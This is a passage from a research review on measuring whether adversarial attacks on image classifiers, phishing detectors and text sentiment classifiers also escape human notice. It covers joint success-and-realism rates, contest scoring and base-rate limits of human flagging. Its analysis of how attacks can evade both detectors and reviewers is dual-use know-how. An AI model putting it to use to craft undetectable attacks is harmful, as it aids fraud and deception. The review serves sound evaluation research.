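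The Fréchet distance (FID) can help compare attacks if each set contains the same photographs and there are thousands of them. As in human studies, unattacked pictures from the same generator or editor are a useful control. In the study by Shaar and colleagues, rebuilding alone gave an FID of 34.6, compared with 96.9 for the full attack. An attack that succeeds only a few hundred times doesn't produce enough pictures for this measure. The kernel distance is safer for small sets, though its result may vary a lot with the choice of pictures. The Inception score is unsuitable for any of these comparisons because a successful attack can raise or lower it without changing how the pictures look.

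A model such as GPT-4o is the best of these options for deciding whether to pay for a human study. If its ratings of genuine and adversarial pictures differ widely, people will probably notice the attack too, and the attack's creators can improve it before running the study. If the ratings are close, the creators should run the study, because people may see flaws that the model missed. The gap in ratings is a better basis for this decision than the share of pictures the model flags.

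None of these measures can establish that an attack is imperceptible or reliably identify the individual pictures that people will find suspicious. Fazlija and colleagues suggest using their 34,000 human ratings to build a measure that agrees better with people. Such a measure could easily learn the flaws of the six attacks, such as grey casts and damaged lettering, and miss those of a new one, so its developers should test it on attacks they did not use to build it.

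## Scoring success and realism together

An attack paper usually reports how often its pictures fool the model and, separately, how real they look. Good averages on both measures don't guarantee that the same pictures fool the model and look real. An attack often has to damage a picture before the model gets it wrong, so the pictures that fool the model may be the ones people can tell were altered. The most realistic pictures may be ones the attack barely changed, which the model still labelled correctly.

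### The joint rate

The joint rate is the share of all attempts in which the model errs, people keep the intended label and people do not flag the picture as altered or fake. For N attempts, it is

J = (1/N) × Σ mᵢkᵢuᵢ

For picture i, mᵢ is 1 if the model is wrong, kᵢ is 1 if people still give the intended label, and uᵢ is 1 if they don't flag the picture. Each is otherwise 0, and a picture counts only if it passes all three tests. When viewers disagree, uᵢ can be the share who didn't flag the picture.

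The ten pictures below are invented.

| Picture | Model errs | Label kept | Not flagged | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 to 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 to 10 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The model errs on 60 percent of the pictures, people keep the label on 90 percent, and they leave 50 percent unflagged. Multiplying these rates gives 27 percent, but only picture 6 meets all three conditions, so the joint rate is 10 percent. If people had left pictures 2 to 6 unflagged instead, the separate rates would be the same but the joint rate would be 50 percent. With the original flags, the joint rate would be zero if picture 6 had lost its label instead of picture 1.

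### What counts as an attempt

The rates can be multiplied if each one covers only the pictures that passed the previous test. In the example, the model gets 6 of 10 pictures wrong, 5 of those 6 keep their label, and people fail to flag 1 of those 5, so the product is 10 percent. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) splits its score this way, into the success rate and an average reward for small changes among the successes. A human study can therefore show people only successful pictures, as long as it also reports how many attempts failed.

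The right denominator depends on how much a failure hurts the attacker. An attacker with a copy of the model can test pictures privately and discard the failures, so the share of successes that people accept best describes what viewers will see. If every attempt goes to a live system, the denominator should include the failures too. An attacker who can also discard pictures with visible flaws will care mostly about how many attempts it takes to get a usable picture. At a joint rate of 10 percent, it takes ten on average.

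Researchers also need to state whether they count success per starting photograph or per try. SemanticAdv used up to 1,000 tries on each photograph, so its success rate per photograph is far higher than its rate per try.

False alarms limit the joint rate. If people flag 20 percent of genuine photographs, an attack that always fools the model and leaves no visible trace will have a joint rate of only about 80 percent. The images shown to people should be a random sample of those that fooled the model, because researchers who choose the images themselves can leave out unrealistic ones.

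### Comparing attacks at equal strength

Most attacks have a setting that trades realism for success. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) measured both at five settings of an attack called NES. Groups of 11 workers judged whether each face was altered, and the study used the majority answer.

| Limit on the change | Attack success | People's accuracy | Average queries to the model |
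|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.0% | 47% | 5,287 |
| 12 | 85.2% | 47% | 4,331 |
| 14 | 91.6% | 56% | 3,629 |
| 16 | 95.6% | 64% | 3,069 |
| 18 | 98.6% | 61% | 2,644 |

NES succeeds 98.6 percent of the time at one setting, and people judge its pictures correctly only 47 percent of the time at another, so quoting the two figures together could mislead even though each is true. The small drop in accuracy at the highest limit is probably chance, since each figure is based on about 100 pictures. The joint rate of success and realism can't be calculated from this table, because people's accuracy combines their answers on altered and unaltered faces.

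Researchers can compare two attacks fairly by adjusting them until they succeed equally often and then comparing how their pictures look. Song and colleagues roughly matched success rates before their pair tests. Liu and colleagues compared a norm-bounded attack that sets a separate limit for each picture with one that uses a fixed limit. At 80 percent success, the attack with separate limits scored up to 43 percent higher on a reward equal to 1 divided by the size of the change. The result doesn't establish that people would prefer its pictures, because the reward measures only the size of the change.

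Researchers can also hold visibility constant and compare success. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used judgements from paid workers to set small, medium and large limits for each of several attacks, so that different attacks at the same level were about equally visible. It then compared how often the attacks fooled a classifier trained to resist them.

Comparing two attacks at one strength can still mislead if one is better at low strength and the other at high strength. Plotting success against detection at several strengths would show this. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people that could supply the detection data. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, one untouched and four with pixels changed by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps. Measuring success at the same four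 limits would complete the curve. However, participants could compare versions of the same photograph, which a real viewer usually can't do.

Even a joint score can hide a trade-off. When Liu and colleagues added adaptive limits to their unrestricted attack, its joint score rose from 28.8 to 31.3 percent. The success rate rose from 51.3 to 58.3 percent, but the average reward among successful pictures fell from 0.562 to 0.536, meaning the attack had changed those pictures slightly more. Authors should therefore report the success rate and average reward alongside the joint score.

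### SCOOTER's success rates

Fazlija and colleagues tried each of their seven attacks on all 2,966 photographs but showed people only the successful pictures, so the average ratings don't reflect how rarely some attacks worked. The last column below, which is not part of their analysis, gives the highest joint rate each attack could have had.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rating of successes | Highest possible joint rate |
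|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 14% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 18% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 5% |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 6% |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.518 | 3% |

Ratings of "probably modified" and "definitely modified" count as flags. For a given average, the share of unflagged ratings is highest if every flag is a −2 and every other rating is a 0. For Natural Color Fool, that share is (2 − 1.687)/2, or about 16 percent, which limits the joint rate to 16 percent of 92.2 percent, or about 14 percent. The true joint rates are probably well below these limits, because people also gave ratings of −1, +1 and +2. Fazlija and colleagues didn't ask raters what the pictures showed, so some pictures may no longer match their labels, especially those from ACA.

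These limits don't rank the attacks, but they show why the average rating can't rank them either. AdvPP's pictures looked much better than ACA's, yet at most 6 percent of AdvPP's attempts could have passed both tests. ACA succeeded five times as often, so it might have done better. Anyone can settle this by using the published ratings to count the successful pictures that people didn't flag.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the model doesn't correlate with imperceptibility. But the rank correlation between success rate and average rating across their seven attacks is about −0.89, which suggests a negative relationship. Seven attacks are too few to establish a general law, but we would expect this pattern if fooling the model usually requires a visible change.

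### What the hardened model does to the result

SCOOTER's victim model was hardened against small pixel changes, which may have forced the attacks to make cruder edits than they would need against an ordinary model. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack must reliably fool robust networks. Fazlija and colleagues also favoured photographs that the victim model labelled correctly with the highest confidence, which probably made the model harder to fool.

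Bhattad and colleagues got a very different result for cAdv in their own pair test in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019). Workers chose the cAdv picture as the realistic one 47.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if they couldn't tell. In SCOOTER, cAdv pictures had one of the worst average ratings. The hardened model may explain part of this difference, but workers in the earlier test also saw each pair for only three seconds, while SCOOTER's raters had unlimited time and had passed a test of spotting edits.

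Fazlija and colleagues answer the concern about using a single victim with their count of how many of four ordinary classifiers each picture also fooled. They argue that if visible flaws were specific to the hardened victim, this count should be related to the human ratings.

| Attack | Labelled correctly by an ordinary ResNet-50 | Fooled none of the four | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
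| Natural Color Fool | 65.6% | 60.7% | −0.03 |
| DiffAttack | 52.6% | 42.4% | −0.16 |
| ACA | 26.6% | 17.0% | −0.07 |
| cAdv | 74.5% | 63.9% | 0.08 |
| SemanticAdv | 95.3% | 92.4% | 0.06 |
| AdvPP | 85.5% | 75.9% | −0.06 |

The correlations are all close to zero, although those for DiffAttack, ACA and cAdv are distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that pictures that fool more models don't look much better or worse. But it answers only part of the objection, because the attacks made every picture to fool the hardened model. If fooling that model had required all the edits to be twice as strong, every rating might have fallen while the correlations stayed close to zero. For SemanticAdv, there is also little variation to correlate, because 92 percent of its pictures fooled none of the extra models.

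GA-DMI-FSA provides more direct evidence. It set the size of its changes using ordinary classifiers, without access to the hardened model, yet people still rated its pictures about one point below genuine photographs. However, they saw only the 108 of its pictures that also fooled the hardened model, and these may have been the most heavily changed. Ratings of a random sample of its other pictures would show whether this selection lowered the score.

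It also isn't clear that training a model to resist pixel changes makes it harder to fool with colour and texture. Liu and colleagues tested GA-DMI-FSA on six adversarially trained models, which lost between 40 and 57 percent of their original accuracy. Swin-L, an ordinary model, lost 38 percent. The 3.6 percent success rate in SCOOTER may therefore be due in large part to the photographs, which were especially easy for the victim model to label.

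### A contest that scored both

The organisers of the 2021 contest on unrestricted attacks built realism into the score. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* describes three stages, each with 5,000 photographs. In the first two, a program calculated

score = 100 × S × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(L − 0.2))

S is the share of pictures that fooled the target models. L is the LPIPS distance from the originals, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. A team with 80 percent success, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS distance of 0.3 would score about 62.

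This formula multiplies separate averages. Suppose a team heavily changed 60 percent of the photographs, each by an LPIPS distance of 0.33, and left the rest untouched. The average distance would be just under 0.2, so the team would get full marks on LPIPS even though every picture that fooled the models was heavily changed. None of the top five teams describes doing this, but contestants had plenty of opportunity to adapt to the formula. The contest allowed five submissions a day, updated its leaderboard hourly and offered $100,000 in prizes, according to its web page, Tianchi's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* (2021).

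In the final stage, the organisers ran each finalist's program on new photographs, and five annotators compared each picture that fooled the model with its original. A picture scored nothing if the majority thought its meaning had changed. Otherwise its score was its average quality rating divided by 5, and the maximum total was 5,000. This is close to a joint rate, since a picture had to both fool the model and keep its label to score anything. But quality earned partial credit, so five barely recognisable pictures could score as much as one perfect picture, even though the perfect picture would be more useful to an attacker who had to get past a guard.

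In the published rules, a quality of 1 is the best and 5 is the worst, but the formula gives higher scores for higher quality numbers. The winning team treated 5 as the best, so the printed scale is probably reversed.

| Team | Machine score, stage 1 | Machine score, stage 2 | Final human score | How the team limited its changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.0 | 74.9 | 2,210 | Smallest pixel limit expected to work |
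| GoodAdv | 42.4 | 57.3 | 2,114 | Favoured fine detail over broad areas |
| DemiguiseWoo | 84.7 | 63.3 | 1,861 | Penalised LPIPS and pixel differences |
| Advers | 87.8 | 66.3 | 1,816 | Pixel limit of 32 steps |
| fangzheng00 | 71.2 | 56.4 | 1,805 | Pixel limit of 16 steps |

GoodAdv had by far the lowest machine score of these teams in the first stage but came second when people judged the pictures. Advers went from first to fourth. It fooled the models 95.5 percent of the time in the final, compared with about 78 percent for the winner, but its successful pictures averaged only about 1.9 out of 5 for quality, while the winner's averaged 2.85. (These averages count pictures that lost their meaning as zero.)

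The winning team, Liu and colleagues, used a norm-bounded attack. For each photograph, their program tried pixel limits from 4 to 64 brightness steps and stopped once a set of substitute models gave the correct label a probability below 1 percent. Fazlija and colleagues class this as a restricted attack because it limits how much the pixels can change. The fourth-placed team tried many methods and chose pixel noise because it had "a higher machine score".

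A contest meant to explore large, visible changes therefore rewarded attacks that stayed close to the original. The organisers included LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online, but it also penalised every convincing change of colour or background. The human judging had the same bias, since annotators saw the original beside the altered picture and the top quality level required the two to be basically consistent. The dog in front of the recoloured green wall could lose marks even if nobody seeing that picture on its own would have suspected it.

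The target models probably favoured pixel noise as well. The organisers used ordinary classifiers in the first two stages, with some blurring and padding of the pictures. Liu and colleagues later found that their winning attack lowered one hardened model's accuracy only from 66.9 to 64.7 percent, while their unrestricted attack lowered it to 28.5 percent. A different kind of attack might have won if the target had been hardened and the judges had never seen the originals.

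## What people notice outside an image test

In most of the image studies, participants knew that some pictures were fake, could look for as long as they liked, saw about as many fakes as real ones, and had no other task. Someone who scrolls past a photograph while reading the news has none of these advantages.

A warning makes people search for flaws that they would otherwise ignore. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, cite earlier phishing research in which strongly prompted participants did better than unprompted ones. Less viewing time should mainly help subtle attacks, because a viewer may miss garbled lettering in a corner but will still notice a bright red lizard. A second task takes attention away from the picture and gives people a reason to carry on even if something looks slightly wrong.

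Some differences between everyday viewing and experiments work against the attacker. Ordinary viewers often know who sent a picture, which web address they are visiting and what they expected to find there, and most experiments remove these clues.

### How rarity changes what a flag means

Participants in the study by Shaar and colleagues flagged 43 percent of DiffAttack's images and 8.5 percent of the clean photographs as modified. Suppose reviewers on a website flag images at the same rates, and one image in a thousand there is adversarial. A million images would divide as follows.

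| | Images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 430 | 570 |
| Genuine | 999,000 | 84,915 | 914,085 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 85,345 | 914,655 |

Only 430 of the 85,345 flagged images are adversarial, or about 0.5 percent. In general, if H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of images that are adversarial, the share of flags that are right is

Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

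If half the images were adversarial, 83 percent of the same reviewers' flags would be right. The reviewers are equally perceptive in both cases, but the website has far more genuine images that they could flag by mistake.

A flag raises the chance that an image is adversarial from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, so a website that deleted every flagged image would delete nearly 200 genuine ones for each adversarial one. The reviewers would also need more than 1,900 hours to check a million images at seven seconds each, about the pace of SCOOTER's participants, and they would miss 570 of the 1,000 attacks.

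Making these reviewers more reluctant to flag images would not solve the problem. Their sensitivity, d′, is about 1.2, so if they flagged only 1 percent of genuine images, they would catch about 13 percent of the adversarial ones, and 1.3 percent of their flags would be right. For half of their flags to be right, they would have to flag so rarely that they caught fewer than one adversarial image in a million, assuming that the normal curves behind d′ hold that far from the average. People probably become more reluctant to flag images anyway when adversarial ones are rare, because someone who has found nothing wrong with thousands of images has little reason to suspect the next one.

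Requiring two reviewers to agree would help a little. If they judged independently, they would both flag 18 percent of the adversarial images and 0.7 percent of the genuine ones, so 2.5 percent of the images they both flagged would be adversarial. But the gain would be smaller in practice, because a photograph with strange lighting is likely to mislead both reviewers.

Human review works better when the cases have already been filtered. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sends only uncertain cases to analysts. If one in ten of those cases were adversarial and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 36 percent of the analysts' flags would be correct. A site could also combine the opinions of many viewers. Out of 100 people, about 43 would flag a typical adversarial image, and eight or nine would flag a typical genuine one. Those totals are easy to tell apart,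 although some genuine photographs would attract far more flags than average.

An attack that people can often detect may still succeed. An attacker who submits five different pictures, each with an independent 43 percent chance of being flagged, has a 98.5 percent chance of getting at least one past a single reviewer. A supervisor who has seen that almost all flags are wrong may also dismiss a correct one. The odds are much worse for an attacker who needs one picture to get past everyone. With ten independent viewers as alert as the participants, the chance that nobody flags it is about 0.4 percent.

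### A glimpse of a cat

A very short look can also change what people think they see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Each session used one pair of classes, either cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten images of random noise that interrupted further processing of it. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to say which class they had seen.

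The attack changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps to make ten neural networks choose the other class in the pair. The researchers gave each network an extra layer that blurred the picture outside its centre, as the eye does, hoping that changes that fooled the networks would also affect people.

Any noise can make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise. To separate this from the effect of the attack, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern of changes upside down and added it to the same photograph. The noise kept its amount and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. In another control, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog".

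In that second control, people chose the attack's target class more than half the time for all three pairs, which wouldn't happen if the changes only made pictures harder to see. They were also less accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones. This was true of 29 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, and 22 of the 35 were less accurate on attacked photographs than on those with the upside-down pattern. The corresponding counts were 19 and 16 out of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 and 23 out of 32 for vegetables.

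The attack had a real but modest effect, lowering accuracy by less than 10 percent, as Dujmović and colleagues note. Individual pictures could have a much larger effect. For example, four of the six people who briefly saw one altered picture of a spider called it a snake.

Participants may still have noticed the changes. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made them large enough to see on the screen, and judged that people with unlimited time would still give the original label. But they never asked participants whether a picture looked altered. The labels participants chose don't show this, because someone could mistake a cat for a dog and still notice that its fur looked strangely grainy, or recognize the cat and notice nothing odd.

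The two outcomes also matter to different attackers. An attacker who only wants to fool the classifier gains nothing if a guard also misreads the picture, and may lose if the guard's mistake draws attention to it. A wrong snap judgement directly helps an attacker who wants drivers to misread a road sign. The experiment is an imperfect guide even to that attack, because a driver who glances at a sign doesn't then see ten screens of noise, and can look again.

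Giving people more time, but not unlimited time, is closer to ordinary use. People could not reliably pick out cAdv pictures in the pair test by Bhattad and colleagues, but SCOOTER's participants found them easy to spot. The pair test's three-second limit may partly explain the difference. A study could isolate the effect of viewing time by randomly assigning people to different time limits and showing them the same pictures.

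### Painted cars in a driving simulator

Attacks on real objects have to work from several distances and angles, and people also see the objects under changing conditions. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how natural such attacks look on cars in a driving simulator. They rendered 2,688 pictures covering seven versions: a clean car, a car with harmless decorative paint, and cars carrying one of five published attacks. The pictures varied in background, lighting, distance and viewing angle.

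The researchers recruited 126 participants on campus. Each person rated the naturalness of 320 pictures from 1 to 5 after seeing each one for 2.5 seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. Each picture received at least ten ratings.

Clean cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. Even the clean cars scored more than a point below the maximum, perhaps because they came from a simulator. The painted cars serve as a second control, because people may find an elaborate design unnatural without suspecting an attack. Comparing the attacks with harmless paint separates adversarial patterns from unusual ones.

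Pictures looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light and from certain angles, and changing these conditions alone could raise naturalness by up to 35 percent. On average, the UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some angles. A researcher who photographed both cars from one spot could therefore find either attack more natural, depending on the spot.

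Attacks received lower ratings when people's gaze was more concentrated or when they looked at the vehicle for longer. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could design patterns that draw less attention. However, the eye-tracking data show only a correlation. People may look at a car more because it looks strange, in which case drawing their gaze elsewhere wouldn't make it look more natural. Li and colleagues also tested DAS, an attack meant to evade human attention, but people's gaze did not differ distinctly between DAS and the other attacks.

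A low rating also doesn't mean that anybody would intervene. A driver who finds another car's paintwork odd will probably keep driving, and unlike the participants, drivers have to watch the road rather than judge naturalness. The study is better evidence against claims that these attacks look natural than evidence that people would stop them. In a survey of 48 papers on physical attacks, Li and colleagues found 20 that called their attacks natural or stealthy, and 11 of those reported no experiment to check the claim.

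### Phishing pages that also fool the detector

Phishing pages imitate real websites to steal passwords or other private data, so they must fool both people and detectors. Yuan and colleagues tested both requirements. They trained a detector that caught 98 percent of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4 percent of legitimate ones. They then changed phishing pages in four ways and kept pages that the detector missed. The changes were adding small images at the bottom of the page, introducing typing errors, showing the password as the user typed it, and adding a background image.

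The researchers also used real attackers' pages from the set of 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected from a commercial detector.

The study had 470 participants, all from the United States, in two groups of 235. Everyone knew it was about phishing. Each person saw screenshots of 15 pages from 15 well-known brands and rated each page from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate", with no neutral option. Seven of the pages were legitimate. The other eight were ordinary phishing pages for one group. For the other group, they were four laboratory pages, one for each change, and four pages from real attackers.

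| Type of page | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Legitimate, first group | 86% |
| Legitimate, second group | 88% |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Laboratory pages with typing errors | 85% |
| Other laboratory pages | 50–56% |
| Pages from real attackers | 63% |

(A footnote describes the two halves of the rating scale the wrong way round. This is probably a slip, because participants' written reasons fit the published rates.)

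The ordinary phishing pages are the key control. People caught about half of them, so a 56 percent detection rate for pages with an adversarial change does not by itself show that the change gave them away. Typing errors clearly made pages easier to catch, while replacing the whole background did not, although it altered far more of the screen. The size of a visible change therefore does not reliably predict how suspicious it makes people.

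Participants' explanations support this. Of the answers about pages with typing errors that the researchers could classify, 74 percent came from people who correctly suspected the page and mentioned the errors. For pages with a new background, only 4 percent of the answers came from people who correctly suspected the page and mentioned the background. People can also reject an adversarial page without noticing what makes it adversarial. Another 48 percent of the answers about new backgrounds came from people who correctly called the page phishing but gave unrelated reasons, such as too many competing brands at the top.

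Yuan and colleagues conclude that three of the four laboratory changes did not make pages more suspicious. Their tests found no significant difference from ordinary phishing, which people detected 51 percent of the time. For visible passwords, however, the statistical model gives a range of about 49 to 63 percent, so they could have had no effect or raised detection by more than ten percentage points.

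Another weakness of the comparison between groups is that only the second group saw pages with planted typing errors, which may have made them more suspicious of other pages. But they were no more likely than the first group to reject legitimate pages, so any general increase in suspicion was probably small.

Evading the commercial detector seems to have made real attackers' pages easier for people to spot, since participants caught them more often than ordinary phishing pages. Even so, warned participants accepted 37 percent of these pages. A phisher who contacts thousands of people can profit from a much lower rate.

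People who said they visited a brand's website at least sometimes were slightly less accurate on that brand's pages. Yuan and colleagues suspect these people were overconfident. Familiarity apparently made them trust a recognisable page, even though it might also be expected to help them spot a wrong background or logo.

They describe the results as an upper limit on what users would detect, because the warning put participants on guard. It is reasonable to expect the warning to raise detection, but the screenshots could have lowered it, because they left out web addresses and didn't let people interact with the page. Earlier research suggests that most users make poor use of web addresses, but some would catch a fake that way. In an earlier study, Draganovic and colleagues showed people 18 evasive pages without telling them that the study was about phishing. They included no ordinary phishing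 pages for comparison, so they couldn't measure how evasion affected detection.

### Sentences with the wrong synonym

Unlike an image, text can't be changed by an amount too small to see. If an attack replaces one word, anyone who compares the two versions can find the change, so researchers have to ask whether the new sentence keeps its meaning and reads naturally.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The classifiers judged whether reviews were positive or negative. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, but a human reader might well judge the altered review negative too.

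The researchers asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether the sentences were similar, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. A grammar checker found more errors after the change than before in 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's.

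In a separate test, judges tried to tell real film-review sentences from ones altered by TextFooler, and were right 69.2 percent of the time. Morris and colleagues then made the attack stricter by requiring closer synonyms, more similar sentences and no new grammatical errors. The judges' accuracy fell to 58.8 percent, and the average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on film reviews dropped from 86.6 to 10.6 percent. As with pictures, much of the attack's apparent strength had come from changes people could notice.

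A later study covered many more attacks and people. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people judge more than 3,000 short reviews, including some altered by one of nine attacks that replace words. Each person first saw five original and five adversarial texts, one at a time, and never both versions of the same text. For each, they said whether the review was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who suspected a computer then marked the words they thought it had changed.

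Participants gave the intended label to 71.9 percent of the adversarial texts and 88.8 percent of the originals. People disagree with the recorded label of some unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error. For texts altered by an attack called IGA, people chose the intended label 87.5 percent of the time, almost as often as for originals. For BAE and CLARE, they chose it 55.4 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer on many of those texts.

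People thought a computer had altered 60.3 percent of the adversarial texts, but also 21.4 percent of the originals. These rates give a d′ of about 1.05, similar to people's sensitivity to DiffAttack's pictures. Noticing that a text has been altered seems easier than finding the changes. When participants suspected an adversarial text, they found 45 percent of the changed words. In a later task that told them how many words had changed, they found 52 percent.

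Participants were more suspicious of adversarial texts they found unclear. They thought a computer had altered 87 percent of the texts they rated least clear, compared with 26 percent of those they rated very clear. An attack that swaps in an awkward synonym may therefore both obscure the message and make the text look artificial.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less likely to suspect a text if they saw grammatical errors in it, but they may have reversed the answers. The question was whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "no" meant that it contained errors, and the published table shows suspicion of 73.0 percent under "no" and 44.6 percent under "yes". This would mean that errors made people more suspicious, as one would expect. A reversal would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when people see its texts alone, but the fewest new errors when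 they compare its texts with the originals. The published answers should be enough to check whether the answers were reversed.

Both studies used short English reviews, and Dyrmishi and colleagues' were at most 50 words long. A strange word may attract less attention in a long report, or more in a formal letter. Participants also had to judge every text, whereas someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant mainly wants to know whether the food is good.

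### When harmless pictures look fake too

A flag is weaker evidence that something is fake when people also flag genuine material. The table applies the earlier calculation to four kinds of fake. The last row uses HYPE's results for StyleGAN faces, which did not involve an attack on a classifier.

| Fakes | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are right if half are fake | Flags that are right if one in 1,000 is fake |
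|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack pictures, Shaar and colleagues | 43.0% | 8.5% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial phishing pages, Yuan and colleagues | 62% | 12% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Altered reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues | 60.3% | 21.4% | 74% | 0.3% |
| Generated faces, Zhou and colleagues | 37.8% | 39.3% | 49% | 0.1% |

People caught a much larger share of the altered reviews than of DiffAttack's pictures. If fakes were rare, however, their flags would be right less often for reviews than for pictures, because they also doubted so many of the original reviews. With the faces, people labeled real ones fake slightly more often than generated ones, so a flagged face was no more likely to be generated than an unflagged one. HYPE dates from 2019, and generators have improved since, so the task is probably harder now.

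Flags become even less useful for finding attacks when most generated pictures are harmless. Suppose that a fifth of the website's million images are harmless pictures made with AI, such as advertisements and illustrations, and that people flag 40 percent of these as fake. If reviewers flagged photographs and adversarial images at the same rates as before, they would make about 148,000 flags, including 80,000 on harmless generated pictures and 430 on adversarial images. The share of flags that catch an attack would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 percent.

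The reviewers would often be correct that a picture was synthetic, but the website needs to detect attacks. A smooth texture or a deformed background can come from an attack or from an ordinary image generator, and reviewers can't tell which. If the website removed everything that looked generated, it would lose many harmless images and still miss most attacks that resemble photographs.

An obviously synthetic picture can also go unnoticed on a site full of generated illustrations, though it would stand out among passport photographs or X-rays. A test that compares adversarial pictures only with photographs would therefore overestimate how likely people are to notice them on the illustration site.

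A more realistic test would add harmless generated pictures as a third group and make attacks rare. But if one image in a thousand were adversarial, a participant would have to view 10,000 images to see ten attacks, which would take more than 19 hours at seven seconds each. Researchers could instead show 100 images to each of 1,000 people, with one adversarial image in each set. Attacks would still be ten times as common as in the example, but few participants would learn to expect them. The researchers could also give people another task, such as choosing pictures for a holiday brochure, and record whether anyone reported a problem without being asked.
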